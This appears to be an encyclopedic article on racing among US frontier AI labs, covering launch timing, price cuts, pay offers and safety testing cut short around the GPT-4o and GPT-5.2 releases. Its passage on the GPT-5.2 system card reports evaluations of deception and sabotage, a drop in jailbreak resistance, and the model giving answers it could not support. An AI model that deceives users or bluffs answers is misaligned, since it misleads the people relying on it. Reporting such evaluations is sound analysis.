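# Release timing, price cuts and talent bidding among US frontier AI labs

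## How launches, prices and pay can show racing between firms

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the best available level. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers, attention and a small pool of researchers, and they often react to one another's plans and decisions. A lab may schedule a launch just before a rival's event, cut its prices after a rival does, or offer a rival's researchers more than their current pay. This rivalry may bring more capable models to market sooner and with less testing, though some of it only moves customers and money from one firm to another.

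### The labs and what they sell

OpenAI makes ChatGPT, whose release in 2022 started a worldwide rush to build similar chatbots. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, also trains AI models. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, makes Grok and is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. The five depend on AI sales to different degrees. "Substantially all" of Anthropic's revenue comes from its AI tools, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, while Google and Meta also earn money from advertising.

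Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, though it also sells subscriptions. Use is measured in tokens, each usually a short word or part of one. Developers build on a model through the lab's application programming interface (API). The API price is what they pay per million tokens, and it is higher for text the model writes than for text it reads. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released in October 2026, costs 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million written at its lower rates, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. At those rates, a job that reads two million tokens and writes 200,000 costs 30 cents. At the higher rates, which depend on prompt length, the same job costs $1.50.

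Labs also compete to hire researchers, and the best-known example is Meta's 2025 offers to researchers at other labs. Labs pay researchers partly in shares that vest, meaning the employee comes to own them gradually. Anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested shares, so a rival usually has to make up for that loss before its offer amounts to a raise.

These competitors are also one another's suppliers and shareholders. Much of the detail comes from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. False statements in an S-1 carry legal liability. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity over terms that run into 2029, according to a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That comes to about $3.1 billion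 a month at full delivery. SpaceX's own AI unit, which contains both xAI and the social network X, took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, as Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported. Anthropic's monthly payments at full delivery should therefore be more than eleven times what that unit took in per month.

Alphabet owns nearly 10% of Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Its shares carry no vote. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Alphabet gains when Anthropic does well, but the stake gives it no say over when Anthropic releases a model. A merger goes much further because it puts formerly competing labs under one owner, with one budget and one release decision.

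### Why conduct can be better evidence than speeches

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right", Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match its proposal for outside evaluators. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counts at least 10 to 12 models and variants that the big US labs launched or updated that month. Anthropic itself launched Claude Opus 5.5 after the essay. Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* describes that launch as an attempt to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

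A lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still keep releasing models for as long as the others do, so Anthropic's launches are not necessarily hypocritical. Amodei had asked for coordination across the industry, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a refusal to slow down alone. Anyone studying rivalry needs to look at the launches, which show what Anthropic does while its rivals carry on, because the essay shows only what Amodei would like the whole industry to do.

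Speeches about safety also fit more than one motive. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says that many of these views are "very genuinely held". He adds that the labs making these speeches face cheaper competition from open-weight models, which customers can download and run themselves, so stricter rules might also suit the labs commercially. Listeners cannot tell the two motives apart from the speeches alone. Speeches also require little sacrifice, whereas a price cut gives up revenue on every token sold, a pay offer commits money, and an early launch can use up days set aside for testing. When a lab makes a sacrifice like that straight after a rival's move, the rival's move is a plausible cause.

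The release of Opus 5.5 is still only a possible example of racing. Training a frontier model takes months, so the launch of GPT-6 Astra may have affected when and how Anthropic released Opus 5.5, but it is unlikely to have affected whether Anthropic built the model. Two reporters described Anthropic as "seeking to keep pace", which is a plausible interpretation, but the launch date alone does not establish it.

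### One nation, or one owner

How much of this rivalry would continue if only one nation had frontier labs, and how much would end if those labs merged? Each question removes a different set of competitors. If no foreign lab existed, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would still have each other to beat. If those five merged, they would still face DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and the other Chinese developers. Only a merger of every frontier lab in the world would leave no rival at all. The nearest thing to it on paper is a single international project, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.)

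Forethought had earlier examined a merger of only Western labs in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it labels a rough research note. It expects a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation might have restrained separate firms anyway. Competition can also improve safety, since rivals have reason to scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference.

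Forethought could not determine whether pooling all Western computing power would intensify or ease the race with China. Pooling might speed up the US project and lengthen its lead, leaving more room to slow down later. But bureaucracy and lost innovation might offset the gain, and China might pool its own labs in response. A project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would also be hard to pause, however far ahead it was.

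Companies could still compete over sales if labs developed frontier models together in a joint project. Forethought raises the possibility that many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell API access to them. Price wars would then continue even though nobody was racing to train a better model, which is one reason to distinguish competition over capability from competition over customers.

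### Four tests

Four tests help to sort any single launch, price cut or job offer.

- Trigger. Does a document, a timestamp or an insider's account tie the move to a US rival? Closeness in time is a hint and no more.
- Foreign rival. Did a competitor outside the United States help to cause the move? General worry about China is not enough, because it hangs over every US launch and so cannot explain why one of them came when it did. President Trump's line that "whoever wins AI, wins" is of this general sort. So is Anthropic's warning to investors, which Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, summarizes, that strict Western rules could let competitors in less-regulated regions move faster.
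- Speed. Did a more capable model arrive sooner, or with less testing? If so, the move belongs to a capability race. If only attention, customers or pay moved between firms, the rivalry was real but AI development went no faster.
- Merger. Would a single owner of the US labs still have had reason to act this way?

The merger test depends on what a single owner of the labs would do, which nobody can observe, so figures that look like evidence of racing are often ambiguous. Anthropic told investors that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers might leave for OpenAI if Anthropic stopped releasing new models, or they might simply move to the newest Claude whenever one appears, in which case a single owner would see much the same figure. Falling prices are ambiguous too. Morningstar, an investment research firm cited by Hürriyet Daily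 News, found that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. Competition surely explains part of that, but cheaper computing and better engineering probably explain another part, and a single owner would have some reason to pass those savings on to sell more. A price cut that follows a rival's within days, with no change in costs, is much harder to explain without competition.

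### An invented launch, moved by a day and by three months

A counter-scheduled launch is one dated to coincide with or come just before a rival's known event. Suppose a US lab called Northlight has finished and tested a model and plans to release it on a Wednesday in June. It learns that Calder, another US lab, will present a model that same day, so it moves its release to Tuesday. The reason, recorded in an internal message, is to be out before Calder. OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o a day before Google's 2024 developer conference looked the same from the outside.

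The message shows what triggered the early launch, and it mentions no foreign firm. Customers got a finished model one day early and Northlight skipped no tests, so the timing affected headlines rather than the pace of development. A single owner of both labs would have had no rival to upstage and would more likely have spaced out the two launches. This kind of rivalry would continue even if only one country had frontier labs. A merger would end it but would do almost nothing to slow AI down.

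Suppose instead that Northlight had planned the release for September and moved it to June. The message again gives Calder as the reason, adding that Calder's model would otherwise win over Northlight's business customers during the summer. To meet the June date, Northlight cuts outside testing from eight weeks to two. The trigger is the same and there is still no foreign rival, but both parts of the speed test now give the opposite result: a more capable model arrives three months sooner, and with less testing. The effect on later releases also matters. If Northlight borrowed engineers from its following model and that one slipped by three months, the lasting gain in speed would be small.

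The merger test also becomes harder to apply. A single owner of the US labs would also want three more months of sales, but many of those sales would replace purchases of its own older models, whereas Northlight hoped to take customers from another company. The owner also wouldn't need to reach customers before Calder did, so it would have less reason to hurry, though still some. If the message had named a Chinese model alongside Calder's, a merger of the US labs would not have reduced the pressure from the Chinese model.

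### Which evidence to trust

Real launches seldom come with so convenient a message. The available evidence falls into five kinds, here in rough order of reliability.

Dated company pages come first as evidence, because a launch post or price list is part of the launch or price change itself. When Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the announcement established both the step and the date. Such pages are weak evidence of motive, because the company chooses what to put in them.

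Court and securities filings come next. Liability gives a company reason to be careful, but the SEC does not check a prospectus for truth, and the cover of Anthropic's states that the SEC has not passed judgment on its accuracy. Risk sections need particular caution. They fill nearly a third of Anthropic's 335 pages, and Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Anthropic's statement that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" shows that it wanted investors to know of the possibility, but not that any model was late. Coverage is also uneven, since Anthropic and SpaceX have filed publicly but OpenAI has so far filed only confidentially.

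Leaked memos rank third. They can contain the reasons managers gave their own staff, which company pages leave out, but somebody chose which memo to leak, and managers also write to motivate people. Anonymous reports rank fourth because readers cannot judge the source. They are sometimes right, as when Anthropic's prospectus confirmed a series of earlier Reuters exclusives about its contents. But those exclusives concerned finances and plans, which a later filing can confirm, while a report about why an executive moved a launch may never be checked this way.

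The last kind of evidence is inference by commentators. Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (2026) traces a "race-like dynamic" to the schism between OpenAI and Anthropic. She may well be right, but a judgment about the firms' whole relationship cannot replace evidence about a particular launch.

All five kinds suffer from selection bias. Journalists write up a launch that coincides with a rival's and pass over one that doesn't, so a collection of famous clashes can show how labs respond to each other but not how often. Chance alone would also produce many clashes. If the five US labs made just six separate launches in September 2026, on weekdays picked at random, two different labs would share a day about half the time. With eleven launches, this would happen about nine times in ten. Nearness to a Chinese launch is even weaker evidence, since ten Chinese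 companies released 16 models that month, or roughly one every two days. Outsiders can also undercount, because a lab that quietly holds a model back may leave no dated page, and then there is nothing to count unless the lab explains itself or an employee talks.

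## OpenAI's announcements around Google's developer conference

Google holds its developer conference, I/O, every May and publishes the date months ahead, so rivals can time their own announcements to upstage it. Android Authority's *Google I/O 2024 confirmed for May 14* (2024) reported the date on 14 March, two months ahead. The next year, Google's *Save the date* (2025) gave more than three months' notice. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before the 2024 conference, and accounts of that launch give unusually direct evidence that competition for publicity can cut into safety testing.

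### The launch of GPT-4o

Google set its 2024 keynote for 10 a.m. Pacific time on Tuesday 14 May, as 9to5Google reported. OpenAI did not publicly announce an event of its own until Friday 10 May. According to VentureBeat, it scheduled a livestream for 10 a.m. Pacific on Monday 13 May. That was exactly 24 hours before Google's keynote. OpenAI was rumored to be presenting a search engine, which would have threatened Google's main business. OpenAI denied the rumors, and Alphabet's shares recovered some of that day's losses on the news, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Announce ChatGPT Product Updates Via Livestream Monday* (2024) reported.

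Google also tried to announce first. About half an hour before OpenAI's livestream, it posted a short video of an AI assistant talking about what a phone's camera was showing. OpenAI then presented GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, and demonstrated spoken conversation with it. At its keynote the next day, Google showed Project Astra, a prototype assistant with similar abilities (unrelated to OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra).

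Only part of what OpenAI demonstrated was ready. The company began giving both paying subscribers and free users access to GPT-4o that day, with tighter limits for free users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*. Free users also gained features previously reserved for subscribers, such as web search, Fortune (2024) reported. The new voice mode, the most striking part of the demonstration, was not yet available, but OpenAI promised an early test version within weeks.

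This confused users, because ChatGPT already had an older voice feature. Willison (2024) pointed out the missing features two days after the launch in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, and on 16 May OpenAI added a notice to its iPhone app that the new mode was coming soon. In June OpenAI postponed the alpha by a month. A small group of subscribers received it on 30 July, eleven weeks after the demonstration, and most subscribers waited until late September. The May date therefore determined when people saw the voice demonstration, but had little to do with when they could use the product. The text and image model reached the public that week, so the date mattered much more for its safety tests.

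### A week of safety tests

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that, according to three people, members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. GPT-4o was the first major model to go through OpenAI's preparedness framework, its procedure for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Testers fitted these evaluations into a single week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

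OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively inside and outside the company, had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work, and would allow more time in future. A preparedness team representative, whom the Post did not name, said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

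The representative had anticipated the problem, and in April he agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team rehearsed the process and arranged for human evaluators in different cities to start as soon as the model was available. The plan was a safeguard, but it also suggests that the leaders considered the launch date harder to change than the model, since the event could have gone ahead on time even after a bad result.

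The Post's account doesn't mention Google as a reason for the date. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) interviewed current and former OpenAI employees and others familiar with the company for *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. Their sources said Google's conference largely dictated the deadline. OpenAI knew Google planned to preview a model with similar abilities, and it chose 13 May to draw attention away from Google and prevent a story that Google was pulling ahead. One source said the safety teams had nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. They begged Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed launches for them, but this time she said the date could not move.

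OpenAI disputed this account and said only its own safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That appears to be the company's only public statement on the choice of date. All the interviewees asked for anonymity, and no OpenAI employee seems to have explained the date under their own name.

The evidence that testing was hurried is therefore much stronger than the evidence for why. A member of the team responsible for the tests admitted that the schedule was tight, and OpenAI promised more time in future. The evidence that Google's conference was the cause comes from anonymous sources and the timing of events. Still, several people inside or close to OpenAI gave that explanation, and Google had published its date before the April discussion of the fallback plan, so OpenAI probably did choose its date because of the conference.

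It is harder to know how much testing GPT-4o would have had if Google had held no conference. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, before Google announced I/O, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. Kahn and colleagues also describe a hurried launch of o1, a reasoning model, four months after GPT-4o. According to one of their sources, Sam Altman pushed o1 out largely to convince investors that OpenAI was still ahead of its competitors. Some staff thought it was not safe enough to release. Google held no conference that September, so OpenAI evidently could rush a launch for other reasons.

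The accounts also disagree on whether the GPT-4o tests were complete. The preparedness representative said that his team had finished them, while Kahn and colleagues report that testing was not fully completed or verified at launch, although a preliminary assessment had found the model safe. One source told them that a researcher later found GPT-4o might pose a "high" risk of persuading people to change their beliefs or actions. Under OpenAI's rules, a "high" rating would have blocked the release. OpenAI replied that the higher ratings came from a flaw in the later tests and that its original "medium" rating was correct. These accounts support the claim that OpenAI tested GPT-4o under severe time pressure, but not that it knowingly released a model that had failed.

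Launching on 20 May instead of 13 May would have roughly doubled the time for these tests, enough for the testers to repeat or check everything they had done. The delay would have made almost no difference to the overall pace of AI development. Competing for headlines can therefore reduce testing considerably even when it brings the next model forward by only a few days.

### Other explanations for the date

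OpenAI had reasons to launch something in spring 2024 regardless of what Google did. More than a year had passed since GPT-4, its last flagship model, and about six months since its last big product event. Competitors' models were catching up with GPT-4 on some benchmarks. Late spring is also a busy season for technology companies, and Microsoft held its developer conference, Build, a week after I/O that year. These reasons could explain a launch between April and June, but they don't explain why OpenAI chose the day before Google's keynote or why its leaders would not give the safety team another week.

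Accounts of GPT-4o's testing make it unlikely that OpenAI released the model simply because it was finished. Shortly before launch, the preparedness team was still waiting for the final model and had an older version in reserve, and the voice mode needed months more work. If OpenAI had based the release date on readiness, it would have had good reason to wait.

Reporters may also have mistaken a coincidence for a deliberate choice. Several inferred intent before the livestream had started. Quartz called the timing "almost definitely not coincidental", and TechRadar's *How to watch today’s big OpenAI launch* (2024) wrote that OpenAI had decided to "gazump" Google. Neither offered evidence beyond the two dates. The case that the timing was deliberate rests on the interviews published in October, because those sources claimed to know why OpenAI had picked the day.

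### Whether a merger would have changed it

None of these accounts mentions a foreign competitor. The people who described OpenAI's motives pointed to Google and investors, both of which would have mattered just as much if no other country had frontier labs.

As in the invented case of Northlight and Calder, a single owner would have had no rival to upstage, so a merger would have removed OpenAI's reason for choosing 13 May. The owner could have let the safety team finish before announcing anything. It would still have had a conference, however, and Google's product teams also work toward the I/O keynote. A fixed date in front of a large audience can leave less time for testing even when there is no rival event to beat. A merger would also have removed one motive behind the o1 launch, since a single owner does not need to convince investors that it is ahead of the other labs.

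### Sora and Gemini 1.5 on the same day

Earlier that year, on 15 February 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5, a model that could process far longer documents than its predecessors. Within hours, OpenAI unveiled Sora, which generates video from written descriptions. Sora drew much of the attention.

The timing of the Sora announcement looks like the same tactic, but the evidence is much weaker. Google had not published the date months ahead, so OpenAI would have needed either a tip or an announcement ready to post at short notice. The second is plausible because the Sora announcement consisted largely of sample videos. The timing could also have been chance, and no insider account like the one about GPT-4o establishes which explanation is right.

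If OpenAI did time the Sora announcement against Google, the timing affected that day's news coverage. It cannot have shortened safety tests before a public release, because OpenAI initially gave Sora only to safety testers and a small number of artists and filmmakers, and did not open it to subscribers until December. Google likewise limited Gemini 1.5 to a preview for developers and business customers.

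### The same weeks in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI did not launch another flagship model on the eve of I/O in either of the next two years. In 2025 the conference ran on 20 and 21 May. On 14 May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users, but developers had been able to use that model since April. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute the move to popular demand and list no other new ChatGPT model until June. On 16 May OpenAI released an early version of Codex, an agent that writes software, and on the second day of I/O it announced that it was buying io, the hardware company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive. The purchase certainly competed with Google for headlines, but it did not affect how long anyone tested a model, and the timing of such a large deal depends on its negotiations.

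Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, the day after I/O ended. This was a major launch, but Anthropic made it at its own developer conference, and a company trying to preempt Google would have launched before I/O. Meta and xAI released nothing comparable that week. Meta had released Llama 4 in early April, and xAI had released Grok 3 in February. The timing was similar in 2024, when Meta released Llama 3 in April and Anthropic made its main releases of the first half of the year in March and June.

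On Friday 15 May 2026, four days before I/O opened, OpenAI told employees that its president, Greg Brockman, would lead all product strategy and that ChatGPT, Codex and its developer platform would become one organization. Tech Times' *OpenAI Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Developer API Under Co-Founder Brockman* (2026) calls OpenAI's planned share offering the clearest explanation for the timing, though it also describes the move as OpenAI countering Google "with an org chart". In addition, the executive whom Brockman had been covering for had gone on medical leave in April. Competition from Google was a reason to reorganize at some point that year, but it does little to explain why OpenAI chose that week. Tech Times cites figures showing that ChatGPT's share of traffic to AI websites had fallen from 86.7% to 64.5% in a year while Gemini's had risen from 5.7% to 21.5%.

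Tech Times published its article before Google's keynote, so it could not rule out a surprise during the conference. OpenAI's release notes show no new ChatGPT model between 18 March and the end of I/O, but they also omit the original release of GPT-5.5, so they don't prove that there was none. OpenAI did not need a conference to respond to Google, since the "code red" that preceded GPT-5.2 came in December 2025 and was prompted by a Google model.

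Anthropic opened a developer event in London on 19 May 2026, the same morning as Google I/O. The digital agency Digital Applied (2026) says in its guide to I/O that Anthropic "counter-programmed" Google, but it offers no evidence of intent, and organizers usually have to book a venue well ahead. Anthropic released tools for developers that day, including a way to run its agents' work inside a customer's own isolated computing environment. The same day, Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, announced that he had joined Anthropic (Oreskovic and Goldman, 2026). He had started work that week, which is enough to explain the timing of his announcement.

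According to SoftwareReviews' *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026), OpenAI and Google both announced that week that they would expand their use of SynthID, Google's invisible watermark for AI-generated content, and C2PA, a shared standard for recording where media came from.

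## OpenAI's "code red" after Gemini 3 and the release of GPT-5.2

A rival's better model can put more pressure on a lab than a rival's conference does, because the lab may lose customers until it responds. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it outperformed ChatGPT on several benchmarks. On 1 December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

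### What Altman ordered

Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted the chatbot to adapt better to each user, generate better images, and respond faster and more reliably, according to MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025). He set up daily calls for the teams responsible and encouraged employees to switch projects temporarily, according to Invezz (2025). OpenAI grades internal emergencies yellow, orange or red. It had already declared a "code orange" over ChatGPT's quality, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

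Altman postponed work on advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he told staff OpenAI was delaying these projects, not scrapping them. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he also wanted to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks.

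Of the rivals mentioned in these accounts, only Google clearly appeared in the memo. Altman told staff that a reasoning model due the following week already outperformed the latest Gemini. Goldman (2025) also mentions Anthropic and Meta, and MacRumors notes that Anthropic's Claude was popular with business customers, but both seem to be describing the market rather than quoting Altman.

Vanguard's *OpenAI beefs up GPT models in AI race with Google* (2025) pointed out that Google can pay for AI out of its advertising revenue, whereas OpenAI had committed tens of billions of dollars to computing without yet making a profit. A Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted said OpenAI might be unable to pay for its computing contracts if rivals kept taking its customers.

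### Whether Gemini 3 brought the release forward

The main evidence for an earlier release comes from Tom Warren of The Verge. Windows Central's *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade* (2025) quotes him as writing that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but was now aiming for 9 December because of pressure from competitors. If he was right, OpenAI moved the release forward by less than three weeks, and possibly by just a few days, since only 20 days of December remained after the actual release.

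Warren did not name his sources. They evidently knew the schedule, because the date he published the week before, which 9to5Mac reported at the time, was off by only two days. However, they may not have known the reason for the date.

OpenAI denied that the code red determined the timing of GPT-5.2's release. Fidji Simo, then its chief of applications, told reporters that the company had been building the model "for many months" and that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). She also said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that it has followed its safety protocols. Executives said it was incorrect to view GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025).

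Simo's statement about the code red is credible, because Altman's memo already promised the model for the following week and so is very unlikely to have set the date. But Gemini 3 had come out 13 days before the memo, which gave OpenAI time to change its plans before Altman wrote it. The executives' denial about Gemini 3 doesn't rule this out. They pointed to the many months of work on the model, which explains why OpenAI had something to release but not why it chose that week.

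Work on GPT-5.2 almost certainly began before Gemini 3 came out. Willison (2025) notes in *GPT-5.2* that the model's knowledge runs to the end of August 2025, eleven months later than GPT-5.1's. OpenAI is unlikely to have added that much new material, tested the result and released it in three weeks. Companies including the legal AI startup Harvey had been testing the model for "several weeks" by the launch, and the reviewer Matt Shumer reported having access from 25 November, six days before the memo. Kahn infers that OpenAI had completed the model before the code red. The testers may have had an unfinished version, but a usable one clearly existed by then.

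Gemini 3 therefore didn't cause OpenAI to build GPT-5.2, though it may well have brought the release forward by a week or two. The claim that OpenAI moved the release up rests on one reporter's unnamed sources, and the executives who deny it had an obvious interest in not appearing rushed.

OpenAI executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The employees apparently wanted a better product rather than more time for safety tests, which had been the concern with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz points out that the report could describe a reckless push or just three dissenters in a team of 25, and he sees no sign of recklessness. OpenAI reportedly planned another model for January to improve speed and personality, which many early users of GPT-5.2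 complained about.

### Signs of shorter testing

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, with each major release. The cards for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 came out 29 days apart. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) is four pages long and includes no outside tests. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, is 26 pages long and includes outside tests by Irregular, a security company, and Apollo Research. Irregular tested the model's hacking skills. Apollo tested for deception and sabotage, and concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming against its developers.

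OpenAI also tested final versions of GPT-5.2 for hacking and AI self-improvement, whereas it had used "near-final" versions in those tests for GPT-5.1. Before the launch, it measured how often GPT-5.2 deceived people in a trial with real users.

GPT-5.1 is a weak baseline for this comparison, though, because OpenAI treated it as an update to GPT-5. Apollo Research had tested GPT-5 before release, according to its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. Neither system card gives the dates or length of testing. GPT-4o's testers fitted their evaluations into a week, so even a long list of tests may have been rushed.

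GPT-5.2's safety results were mixed, although Simo told reporters that it improved on "pretty much every dimension of safety". That was true of the Thinking version, which scored higher than its predecessor in ten of eleven categories of disallowed content and equaled it in the other. The faster Instant version scored higher in five categories and lower in five. It also became easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safeguards, with its score for safe responses falling from 97.6% to 87.8%. OpenAI attributed some of the drop to grading errors and said it would investigate the rest for future updates.

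Results on deception were also mixed. In real use, the share of deceptive responses from the Thinking version fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. But when testers removed the images from questions about charts and demanded answers in a strict format, the model answered anyway 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3%. OpenAI attributed this to the model prioritizing the formatting instruction over acknowledging that it could not answer.

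More time might have fixed some of these problems. However, even before Gemini 3 came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 with known weaknesses, including a lower score on self-harm prompts that contained images.

Testing may already have been short by then. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled having six months, while some testers of o3, a later reasoning model, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The newspaper also reported criticism that OpenAI sometimes tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. Some of GPT-5.2's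 tests used final versions, which partly answers that criticism.

If those sources were right, competition had shortened testing across OpenAI's releases months before Gemini 3. Comparing GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 cannot show this, because OpenAI released both after that change. The time between releases also shrank, from 97 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to 29 days between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI can give each model proper attention if it releases one every month, though a small update may need less testing than a new model.

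### More work on ChatGPT, less on other projects

During the code red, OpenAI moved staff and computing power between projects. Simo described it as a way to "marshal resources in one particular area" and said that ChatGPT had received more resources. This could make ChatGPT improve faster, but only by delaying Pulse, Sora and the other postponed work, so ChatGPT's progress alone is a poor measure of whether OpenAI's research sped up.

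Some research may even have slowed. Schechner and colleagues describe Altman as putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of long-term projects such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* relays the Journal's suggestion that OpenAI "may have to pause" its pursuit of AGI. A complete pause seems unlikely, since training better models for ChatGPT also contributes to that pursuit. But eight weeks spent on personalization and response speed would do less for OpenAI's research than the same time spent on new training methods.

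The release of GPT-5.2 itself did little to speed up AI development, even if it came early. On GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks, the model equaled or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. But it only tied Gemini 3 Pro on the independent Artificial Analysis index. By that measure, OpenAI's customers got a model as good as Google's, which anyone could already use, at most three weeks sooner than planned.

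OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's "adult mode" from December to early 2026 because it wanted to get better at identifying teenagers first. Although competition from Google had put pressure on OpenAI to improve quality, it had not yet pushed down the price of its newest model. OpenAI charged developers more for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1, at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens.

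### Google's alarm in 2022 and OpenAI's in 2026

Three years earlier, Google had declared its own code red. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that it could threaten the future of Search, as Goldman recalls. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that he had redirected teams across the company to work on AI products. Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had given the public only limited access to it. In February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA.

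Google's response to ChatGPT is a clearer example than GPT-5.2 of a rival speeding up a release. Google had been cautious about opening its chatbot to the public, but changed course within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's launch. In January 2023, the Times reported that Google also planned to speed up its internal ethics reviews of new AI products. The alarm therefore affected both the timing of the release and the checks before it, although LaMDA already existed.

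By April 2026, OpenAI's executives had also called Anthropic's rise a "code red" and a "wake-up call", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*. DT Next's *High-wire act* reported that Simo told employees "we really have to nail productivity". She, Altman and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reviewed the company's projects and decided to invest in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, which they hoped to sell to businesses. Calcalist's *Code red* describes the change as a shift away from the consumer market.

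In December, Altman had moved staff toward the consumer chatbot in response to Google. OpenAI partly reversed those priorities a few months later, when it moved resources toward business customers in response to Anthropic. It had also resumed work on advertising products for ChatGPT. The new priorities may have done more for AI research than the old ones, because OpenAI's own researchers can use a better coding tool.

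OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that April, a week after Anthropic's latest model. Some Nvidia employees had been testing GPT-5.5 for several weeks before its release, so Anthropic's launch cannot have caused OpenAI to build it. OpenAI delayed API access until it had added more cybersecurity safeguards. The GPT-5.5 system card lists outside tests by Irregular, SecureBio (a biosecurity group) and CAISI (the US government's center for testing AI). As with GPT-5.2, there is no obvious sign that OpenAI dropped outside testing because of a rival.

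### Foreign rivals and a merger

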